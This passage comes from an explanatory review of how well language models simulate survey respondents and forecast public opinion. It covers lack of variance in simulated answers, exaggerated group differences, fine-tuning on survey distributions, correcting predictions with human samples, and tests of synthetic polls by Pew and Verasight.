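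Each average simulated rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, although that is a lenient test when people's answers vary widely. The spread of the simulated ratings was much less accurate. The gap between partisans' warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones.

An error of this kind can ruin a study designed using simulated data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the partisan gap has grown since 2012, a researcher would need 129 respondents based on the human data but only 16 based on the simulated data, because the model both understated the variation and overstated the growth.

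Newer models still show too little variation when they answer as individuals. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of simulated answers to 22 questions was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that, in one social science experiment, three frontier models produced no variation at all among participants in the same condition. Across the experiments it tested, these models also misjudged effect sizes more than the smaller Qwen3.6-35B did, partly because the usual measure of effect size divides the difference between conditions by the spread of answers, so too small a spread makes every effect look larger.

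Scoring models on individual answers can reward this loss of variety. If a group divides 60/40, a model that always gives the leading answer is right 60% of the time, while one that answers at random in the same proportions as the group is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found this trade-off in World Values Survey questions from 12 countries. The model that most often matched individuals, a version of Tulu 3 70B trained further on the survey, was right 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the spread of people's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was right 50.3% of the time and was the only model whose answers varied more than people's. Its distribution of answers was also the closest to people's, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

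### Exaggerated differences between groups

Language models tend to exaggerate the differences between groups, even though they understate the differences within them. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, and Bisbee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The Democrats it simulated liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the Republicans it simulated were also too extreme. The errors were often 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale.

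Bisbee and colleagues then ran the same regressions on human and simulated answers to see how attitudes varied with age, race, income and other characteristics. The coefficients differed significantly between the two datasets in 48% of cases. In about a third of those cases, they had opposite signs, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings in one dataset was associated with cooler feelings in the other.

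In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked for the same exaggeration in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama 3 models. They calculated how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, which is 0% if all groups have the same average answer and 100% if answers differ only between groups. In the US General Social Survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

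This share rises when groups move further apart, but also when their members become more alike, so it combines both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the gaps between groups directly and found that the models made them two to four times too large. When the task was to pick the group most strongly in favour of something, the models picked the wrong one at least half the time. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

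Shrinking all the predicted differences corrects for this only if the model has the groups in roughly the right order. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found cases in which a model amplified the differences between groups, but the differences it predicted had almost no correlation with the real ones.

### How subgroup errors cancel

A forecast can exaggerate the difference between two groups and still get the national total right. For example, if half of a country's voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and a model overestimates Democrats' support for a policy by as much as it underestimates Republicans' support, the two errors cancel in the national total.

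| | Democrats | Republicans | Country, 50% Democrats | State, 70% Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual support | 70% | 40% | 55% | 61% |
| Forecast | 90% | 20% | 55% | 69% |
| Error (points) | +20 | −20 | 0 | +8 |

The error in the total is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size. Here +20 and −20 cancel exactly, although the forecast widens the gap between the parties from 30 points to 70. In a state where 70% of voters are Democrats, the same party forecasts make the total eight points too high, an error that checking the national figure would not reveal.

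In real forecasts, the errors for different groups partly cancel in the total. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, unfinished draft) compared about 30 models' answers with people's answers to 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered as each of 17,673 respondents. Its average error was 10.3 percentage points for the whole sample, but 17.6 for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. The party errors average 20.6 points when weighted by party size, so about half of the error cancelled out in the total.

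A much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, had one of the lowest median errors for the whole national sample, at 6.7 points. But it was among the least accurate models by party, with median errors of 20.0 points for Democrats, 13.6 for independents and 33.3 for Republicans.

### Uncommon combinations and the order of details

Companies that sell synthetic respondents often promote them for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues tested models on such groups by combining party, race and gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, compared with 24 for Republicans as a whole. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models can't represent uncommon groups. Bisbee and colleagues also found especially exaggerated answers for Black Republicans.

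The pattern is less clear in the size of the errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans, slightly lower than the 29.5 points for all Republicans. Black Democrats had a larger average error than white Democrats, at 20.8 points against 16.5. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so chance could have reversed the recorded majority on a close issue, but it could not explain an average error of 27 points. These results show that the model is unreliable for Black Republicans, but not that the group's rarity is the main cause. Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party when inferring opinions, which would produce large errors for many kinds of Republican.

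They also tested whether the order of a respondent's details matters by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people, in the same words, in 100 random orders. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates were more than ten points apart.

Those ranges compare the most extreme of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so a typical run was much closer to the average, and some of the variation may come from the model's ordinary randomness. Averaging over many orders could reduce the problem. A researcher who runs only one order can't tell whether it is extreme, and the usual margin of error for 200 respondents doesn't include this source of error.

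### Countries other than the United States

Early research on other countries mostly examined whose opinions a model's answers resembled by default. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and used it to test one Anthropic model through its token probabilities. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

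Asking the model how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers closer to Russian opinion overall, while translating the questions into Russian did not. However, some of the answers given from a Russian perspective were stereotyped. On sex between unmarried adults, the model gave a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". Among Russian respondents, about 31% had chosen "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% "morally acceptable".

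Later benchmarks test how well a model predicts the answers of people in a named country. *SocioBench*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses data from more than 480,000 respondents in over 30 countries, collected by the International Social Survey Programme. Models predicted individuals' answers correctly only 30% to 40% of the time, and accuracy differed significantly between topics and demographic groups.

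A figure like this is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the answers are. Using other surveys, Chen and colleagues compared models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On US attitudes, the best model tied with the table at 59% accuracy. On World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. The table has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which also means it can't be built for a question no one has been asked. The comparison is still a strong argument against simulating individuals when a survey already exists, and the models' much larger deficit on the World Values Survey suggests that they contain less information about opinion outside the US.

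The wording of the request also affects the error. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country. GPT-5.4's average distance from national opinion was 0.343 when the prompt named no country, 0.313 when the model played a person from the country, and 0.270 when it predicted how such a person would answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B were also most accurate when predicting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well predicting the person's answers and playing the person. None of these distances could have reached zero, because the models gave one answer per question and a single answer can't match a divided population.

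Wedgwood and colleagues found some of the largest improvements for Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Their measure compares each forecast with the model's default English answer. There is more room for improvement where that answer is further from local opinion, so a large improvement doesn't mean that the models know these countries best.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) test differences between countries more directly in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They asked four models what people in 125 countries believed about their compatriots' willingness to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 7.6 percentage points. The error fell to 5.4 points when the prompt also gave the share of people who were willing to contribute themselves. The same figure made GPT-4o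 mini less accurate because the model relied on it too much. With a fuller set of national data, Claude did about as well as a regression.

All four models made larger errors for poorer countries and for those with less internet access. National income explained between 11% and 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. The survey dates from 2021 and 2022, so its results may have been in the models' training data. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the country names and left the other data in place, the errors barely changed. That suggests the models used the supplied data when they had it, but they could still have relied on memorized results when given only a country's name.

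Models are also worse at following a country's opinion over time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested this in 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times. *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives examples from a question on the importance of religion, where Llama-3.3-70B understated the change in the United States, missed one in Australia, got the direction wrong in India and overstated the change in South Korea. When the prompt gave no date, more than half of each model's predictions corresponded to an earlier survey rather than the latest one, so forecasts from undated prompts may be out of date.

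### Questions that divide people

Hu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of 13 base models with that of their post-trained versions, grouping the questions by the entropy of the human answers, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better.

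On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Many contested questions are more evenly divided, as is the 40/30/20/10 population used earlier, which has an entropy of 0.92 on this scale. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models are trained. Learning to continue text rewards a base model for giving some probability to everything people write, while post-training rewards it for concentrating probability on the answers that raters prefer.

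But the scoring may explain part of this pattern. SimBench divides each error by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, an even split scores 83 on a question that divides people 55/45, and −50 on one that divides them 95/5. Any forecaster that gives nearly even percentages will therefore seem to do well on divisive questions. Base models may benefit from this, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their token probabilities were often nearly even after correction for answer order. SimBench also uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones, so both the type of model and the method of getting its forecast differ. For these reasons, the comparison doesn't show that base models understand controversies better.

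Post-training still helped overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably by making models better at following instructions, and took away 1.7 points by reducing the spread of their forecasts. A post-trained model's confident forecast of a lopsided result on a contested question therefore deserves suspicion.

Entropy also doesn't measure who disagrees with whom. Suppose two questions each divide a country 50/50. On one, 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans say yes, while on the other, each party is evenly split. Both questions have the same entropy, but a model that relies on party stereotypes will do much better on the first. Chen and colleagues' result for confidence in banks resembles the second case, since the models produced a political divide that hardly existed among people. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise found that naming a country improved forecasts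 about religion and gender roles more than forecasts about trust in institutions and democracy. New controversies may also divide people within parties before politicians take sides, and a model's breakdown by party would then be especially likely to mislead.

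## Training on survey data and correcting with human samples

Most of the errors described so far come from models that were not trained to forecast opinion. Researchers with real survey results can train a model on them or use them to correct the model's output. Both methods reduce error, but only a correction based on new interviews also gives a valid margin of error.

### How a model learns to output a distribution

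Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a narrower set of examples. For opinion forecasts, each example contains a survey question with its options, a description of a group, and the share of that group that chose each option. The model reads the question and the description, and the researchers take its token-probability distribution over the answer letters. They then compute a loss, a number that grows as the model's distribution moves away from the survey's. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $P$ is the observed distribution and $Q$ the model's:

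$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

For the population that divides 40/30/20/10, a forecast of 45/30/15/10 has a loss of 0.01, an even split 0.11, and a forecast of 90/8/1/1 about 0.90. The loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose, so training strongly discourages the near-unanimous forecasts that simulated respondents often produce. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss.

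A model could do well on its training questions by memorising the answers, so it should be tested on new questions, and preferably also on new groups and a survey from another organisation.

### Gains on new questions and groups

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions for particular groups. They trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, using the answers of 22 US groups. They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose surveys they had left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and the survey results, before training (with the best of four prompt formats) and after.

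| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Human floor | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

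By these figures, training cut the error by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The paper's summary gives 32% to 46% and 39% to 42%. On OpinionQA, Llama-3-70B closed 27% of the gap between the even split and the human floor before training and 57% after. The smallest trained model also beat the untrained 70B model on both tests. All four are base models from 2023 or 2024. The OpinionQA surveys are older than the models, so some of the gain may come from better recall of published results.

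Suh and colleagues also compared their method with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on the writing of different communities. Modular Pluralism predicted the most common answer more often than prompting did, but its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than that of an even split.

The improvement extended to groups missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, training closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human floor for the 22 training groups, and 45% for age groups, which were not in the training data. The model also learned to use the group label. In the surveys, people with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six education levels after training on only two of them, while the untrained model did not reproduce it.

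More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Extrapolating from this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need a dataset 25 times larger, or roughly 80,000 questions, to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the human floor.

### What training adds for other countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to World Values Survey data from 65 countries. They trained seven models on 46 of the countries and tested them on African and middle-income countries outside the training set, and on new questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random. The table gives similarity scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,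 where 1 means the distributions are identical.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

Forecasting was much harder for new questions than for new countries. Pollsters usually want forecasts for new questions, so the method would be less useful than the 0.88 in the first row suggests.

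In the control, where the prompt named the wrong country, 76% to 89% of the gain remained. The models must therefore have learned mostly how people in general answer such questions, or how survey answers usually spread over the options. Training did make the models more sensitive to the country, as Cao and colleagues emphasise, but on new questions naming the correct country added only 0.02 to 0.03. With or without training, the models' forecasts differed less between countries than people's answers did. Cao and colleagues advise against using such models to simulate surveys for now.

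Training seems able to restore the variety that simulated respondents lack. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two respondents give the same answer to a question. Two random members of the 40/30/20/10 population agree 30% of the time, while two simulated respondents from a 90/10/0/0 forecast agree 82% of the time, 2.7 times as often. In US and international survey data, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before this training. After enough training on people's answers, all four had ratios close to 1.

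A model can match how much people's answers vary and still get their opinions wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on an earlier wave of a Baltimore survey raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual variation in answers from 0.31 to 0.44 across 22 new questions. The correlation for average answers barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69. With so few questions, either change could be due to chance.

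Training on one question at a time also doesn't teach a model how one person's answers relate to each other. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that a model that answered a questionnaire in sequence, with its earlier answers in context, captured these relationships better but usually matched each question's distribution less well. It proposes generating whole questionnaires this way, then reweighting and resampling them until the totals match the forecasts of a model trained on single questions.

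### Polls that do not look like surveys

The General Social Survey and Pew's panel are run by different organizations, but both put carefully worded questions to representative samples. In *MindVote* (2026), Mao, Tao and Wang instead tested models on 1,959 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, plus a machine translation of each, for a total of 3,918. The polls cover subjects such as games, phones and careers. The prompt described the platform's users and the background to the topic.

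Three SubPOP-trained models did worse than general-purpose models of the same family and size. The scores are 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better.

| Model | General-purpose version | SubPOP-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| Even split | 0.701 | – |

The SubPOP version of Llama-3-70B had 25% more error. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, scored 0.892. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys makes a model worse at forecasting opinion on social media.

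The comparison does not establish that, because the SubPOP models were fine-tuned from base models, while the general-purpose versions had been through post-training. Mao and colleagues prompted every model to reason step by step and write percentages in a structured format. Post-training teaches models to follow such instructions, but the SubPOP models had been fine-tuned only to assign probabilities to answer letters. A fair test would compare each SubPOP model with its own base model, using the same method to get a distribution from both.

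MindVote shows, however, that a model that does well on a second survey may not do well in another setting. A model trained on SubPOP learns about opinion, but it also learns a format in which the prompt contains a demographic label and a standard question, and the answer is the next letter. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that such details matter. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost about a quarter to a third of its training gain on familiar questions in new countries. Anyone who plans to use a survey-trained model for another kind of poll should therefore test it on that kind first.

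### Correcting stated percentages with a few survey results

Outsiders usually cannot retrain the leading commercial models on distributions, but they can adjust the percentages a model outputs. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) learned a correction from surveys, whereas Liu and colleagues used no human data when they mixed two distributions from the same model. Suppose a model forecasts that people trust doctors "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all" in shares of 60/20/20/0, and the survey finds 25/50/10/15. Matching each forecast share to the observed one gives four pairs (60 and 25, 20 and 50, 20 and 10, and 0 and 15). A regression fitted to many such pairs converts each new forecast share into a corrected one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 100.

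Across 15 models and three surveys, the correction improved the alignment score in 95% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points out of 100. One to ten human distributions were usually enough for nearly all the benefit. Most of the gain came from forecasts that started out poor. For the five main models, the average score for repeated single answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6, but for stated distributions it rose only from 80.1 to 85.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated distributions scored 91.7 on OpinionQA both before and after.

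Scores rose least, or fell, for the groups that a model already predicted well. In a global survey about science and health, the average score fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe, while it rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa. Much of the Central African gain came from one weak model, OLMo-2-7B, whose score rose from 38.0 to 79.0. Each group had only four to six test examples, so few of these changes were statistically significant. The prompts in this comparison also did not name a group, so every region received the same forecast and the correction could not adapt it to regional opinion.

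It makes sense that so few examples are enough, because the correction learns something simple, mainly how much to flatten a model's percentages. It cannot add knowledge about a question that the model lacks. In the example about doctors, the forecast gave 20% to both "some" and "not much". A regression whose only input is the forecast share must give both answers the same corrected share, although the real shares were 50% and 10%.

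### Using new interviews to correct many predictions

A correction learned from old questions may fail on a new one. Interviewing people about the new question avoids this problem. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of real observations with many predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. The method resembles older techniques that survey statisticians use to combine a sample with census data.

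Suppose a pollster wants to know how many adults support banning private cars from city centres.

1. The pollster interviews a random sample of 1,000 adults, and 52% support the ban.
2. A model predicts the answers of 100,000 other adults from a census file that lists their age, education and similar details. Predicted support averages 62%.
3. The model also predicts the answers of the 1,000 interviewees without seeing what they said. Predicted support averages 61%.
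4. The model was therefore 9 points too high for the interviewees. Subtracting 9 from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

If the pollster treated the 100,000 predictions as interviews, the result would be 62% with a margin of error of 0.3 points, which is precise and wrong. The margin for the corrected estimate depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. According to Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, if the census file is large and the predictions explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in people's answers, then $n$ interviews become worth about

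$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.20, the 1,000 interviews are equivalent to about 1,250, and the margin of error shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.8. An $R^2$ of 0.03 would be equivalent to adding only about 30 interviews.

The calculation can also start from the interviews:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n-\lambda\left(\bar f_n-\bar f_N\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the interviewees' actual support (52%), $\bar f_n$ the model's prediction for them (61%) and $\bar f_N$ its prediction for the census file (62%). With the weight $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate is again 52 − (61 − 62) = 53%. A bias that affects everyone equally cancels out, so the model's predictions only correct for the sample having a slightly smaller share of likely supporters than the population.

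The weight $\lambda$ matters because noisy predictions can make the estimate worse. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 human answers on one question about diet and two about economics and politics. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were on average as imprecise as if the researchers had discarded 32% to 43% of the interviews. When they chose $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, the average gain was between 1% and 7%, depending on how they produced the predictions, and the largest gain was 14%.

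Correction reduced the four methods' average errors in the mean answer from 35–86% to 3–5%. However, the model contributed little to the corrected estimates. The chosen weights on its answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the estimates depended mostly on the 100 people's answers.

The uncorrected SubPOP-trained models had the largest average error, mainly because their error on the diet question was 181%. That question asked for an open-ended account of a day's meals, which was very different from anything in their training data. On the two Pew questions, their errors (45% and 33%) were similar to those of models given only a demographic description (48% and 31%). Two questions are too few to overturn the SubPOP results, but they are another reason to check a trained model on the question of interest.

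Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between training and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for training and the rest for correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its training data are smaller than its errors on other data.

Wei and Zhu measured the benefit for 83 outcomes in two large US surveys, using census data on more than three million people. The best language model predictions helped as much as interviewing 2.8% more people for opinions and 2.6% more for health. For the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, that is about 100 extra people. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. The language models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current. But a better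 one may not add much, since even the models trained on earlier waves could predict only a little from demographics.

Language models have a clearer advantage when a question has not been asked in an earlier wave. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers. Researchers could also use predictions to decide where interviews are most needed. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes dividing interviews between questions according to how hard the model's errors are to correct.

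The guarantee holds only if the interviewees and the census file represent the same population, and the method does not correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. Correcting the estimate for the whole population can also leave estimates for groups wrong, because it misses errors that cancel in the total. Krsteski and colleagues found that correcting the overall diet estimate reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A reliable estimate for each group requires enough interviews within that group.

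### When simulated answers count as evidence

Many studies show that a model matches people on some questions, then treat its answers to related questions as if people had given them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation and argue that it cannot support a firm conclusion about people, however good the match.

Hullman and colleagues draw on econometric work that sets two conditions for replacing people with a model. First, the questions must be absent from the model's training data, since otherwise its success on the tested questions is little evidence of how it will do on others. Second, the model's errors must not bias the estimate under study. A model with low average error can still fail the second condition, because small errors that differ between groups can distort a comparison of those groups. They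 cite a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher can meet the condition about training data by using a model with public training data or a survey newer than the model. The condition about errors is much harder to meet, because checking it requires the human answers that the model was supposed to replace. A synthetic poll sold without interviews on its question therefore has no statistical basis for its margin of error, even if its estimate is close.

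Hullman and colleagues accept simulated answers for exploratory work, such as finding faults in a questionnaire or choosing which hypotheses to test on people. Even in exploratory work, simulated answers can lead researchers to pursue effects that do not exist. In one set of 156 psychology and management experiments, language models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

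They recommend correcting the model's estimates with human data before drawing firm conclusions, but they ask whether a researcher who has interviewed enough people to estimate the model's errors would do just as well with the interviews alone. With the 2.8% gain that Wei and Zhu report, a pollster with 1,000 interviews would get the equivalent of 28 more, so the answer depends on whether running the model and obtaining a suitable census file costs less than 28 interviews.

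## Tests on new polls, elections and digital twins

A company that sells a synthetic poll without interviewing anyone relies entirely on the model's forecast. The fairest way to test such a forecast is to record it before the human answers exist. The model then cannot have seen the results in training, and researchers cannot keep changing the prompt until the forecast matches them. Both problems can inflate a model's accuracy on archived surveys.

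A new poll may repeat an old question. If it's about presidential approval, a model trained on text containing last year's ratings may come close without being able to forecast anything else. A question about last week's military operation is much harder, because the training text contains no opinions about it. Even rewording an old question can make a model's answers less like people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and compared people's ratings with those of language models. The similarity fell significantly, by amounts that varied between models.

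### The Pew Research Center report

Pew published a comparison of synthetic surveys with high-quality opinion polls on September 30, 2026. The synthetic respondents were digital twins, which are models prompted with information about a real person, usually their earlier answers, to predict their answers to new questions. Pew gave each twin a profile and published the prompts and the full list of profile variables.

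Smith and five colleagues conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Most Black adults support Democrats, so a general slant towards one party would not easily explain both errors. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Ahnert and colleagues had found that giving a model a separate profile for each respondent restored much of the missing variety in simulated votes, but Pew's results suggest that profiles restore less of it in answers to opinion questions.

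The study also covered timely questions, respondents' certainty and their factual knowledge. Factual questions pose an unusual problem for a simulation, because a model that can answer correctly has to predict which people don't know the answer. Pew also found that results varied with the AI model used, so anyone buying a synthetic poll should ask which model produced it.

Pew is a nonprofit funded mainly by a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts, so cheap competitors threaten it less than they threaten a commercial pollster. It still has a stake in the outcome. Its US polls rely on a panel of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults, and it does not use AI to create synthetic public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*).

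### Verasight's synthetic polls

Verasight has a more direct interest, since it would lose business if synthetic polls worked. Its reports are still useful because they describe their methods in detail and include the questions on which the models did well.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, summarise three earlier studies and present a fourth. In the first, they gave GPT-4o-mini a paragraph describing each of 1,500 real respondents and had it predict the person's answers. Its estimate of President Donald Trump's overall approval was only about four points off, although it wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump would approve of him. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, it put the wrong side ahead and predicted almost no "don't know" answers. Morris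 reports in *Synthetic Sampling Report* that average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

The second study switched to GPT-5, had the model reason step by step, and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Its forecast of the 2026 congressional vote improved, but its forecast of Trump's approval got worse. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of 11.3 points on immigration.

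The third study, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), compared human and synthetic answers to political and non-political questions that pollsters and market researchers submitted in December 2025. Across 52 questions with 305 answer options, GPT-5.2 was wrong by an average of 14.5 percentage points per option. This average leaves out questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them. With nearly six options per question, the error amounts to a total variation distance of about 0.43. An even split across options scored 0.363 on the different set of questions that Meister and colleagues used.

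### A more elaborate simulation

In the fourth study, published in June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, which they called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records that gave details such as each person's age, education, income and local area. The records contained nothing about politics, so the researchers used statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. They had fitted these models to about 15,000 interviews from surveys that one of the researchers had commissioned from Verasight.

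GPT-5.4 then read each profile and estimated how likely the person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the simulated people to match the population, as pollsters do with real samples, and compared the totals with the 15,000 interviewees' answers, which GPT-5.4 had not seen.

| Question | Average error per answer option (points) |
|---|---|
| Party preference for Congress | 1.8 |
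| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

When half the population would choose an answer, a random sample of 1,000 people is off by about 1.3 points on average, so THESEUS came close to the accuracy of a real poll on its two best questions. But Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in people's answers to both. The profiles already contained estimates of all three, so GPT-5.4 had little left to predict.

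The largest error was on a question about a US operation in Venezuela that took place after GPT-5.4's training. The question measured what people had heard, so it was not contested in the sense used here. Novelty can't explain all the large errors, since one was on statehood for Washington, which is an old dispute. Morris and colleagues conclude that THESEUS did badly where answers depend on things that party loyalty predicts poorly, such as knowledge of an issue or unsettled preferences.

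Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real random sample, ten times as many people would cut the sampling error by about two thirds, but simulated people all share the same model's mistakes. 50+1, a polling aggregator, leaves synthetic polls out of its averages for a related reason. Averaging real polls reduces error partly because different pollsters make different mistakes.

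Stable results from synthetic samples can give false reassurance. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey about plant-based meat three times, a week apart, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results but matched people less well.

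Switching THESEUS to newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and some of these changes made the forecasts worse. The largest improvement came from having GPT-5.4 reason through a person's profile before answering, which reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Neither Ahnert and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues had found a consistent benefit from reasoning. But THESEUS gave the model long profiles and many questions at once, and Morris and colleagues think reasoning kept the model attending to the profile.

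Morris and colleagues also tried to separate the error in the filled-in traits from the language model's error. The traits missed the real national figures by about 3.6 points, and the researchers attribute the remaining 3.0 points of error to GPT-5.4. This subtraction probably understates GPT-5.4's error, because independent errors partly cancel when they combine. If the two errors were independent, GPT-5.4's would be about 5.5 points.

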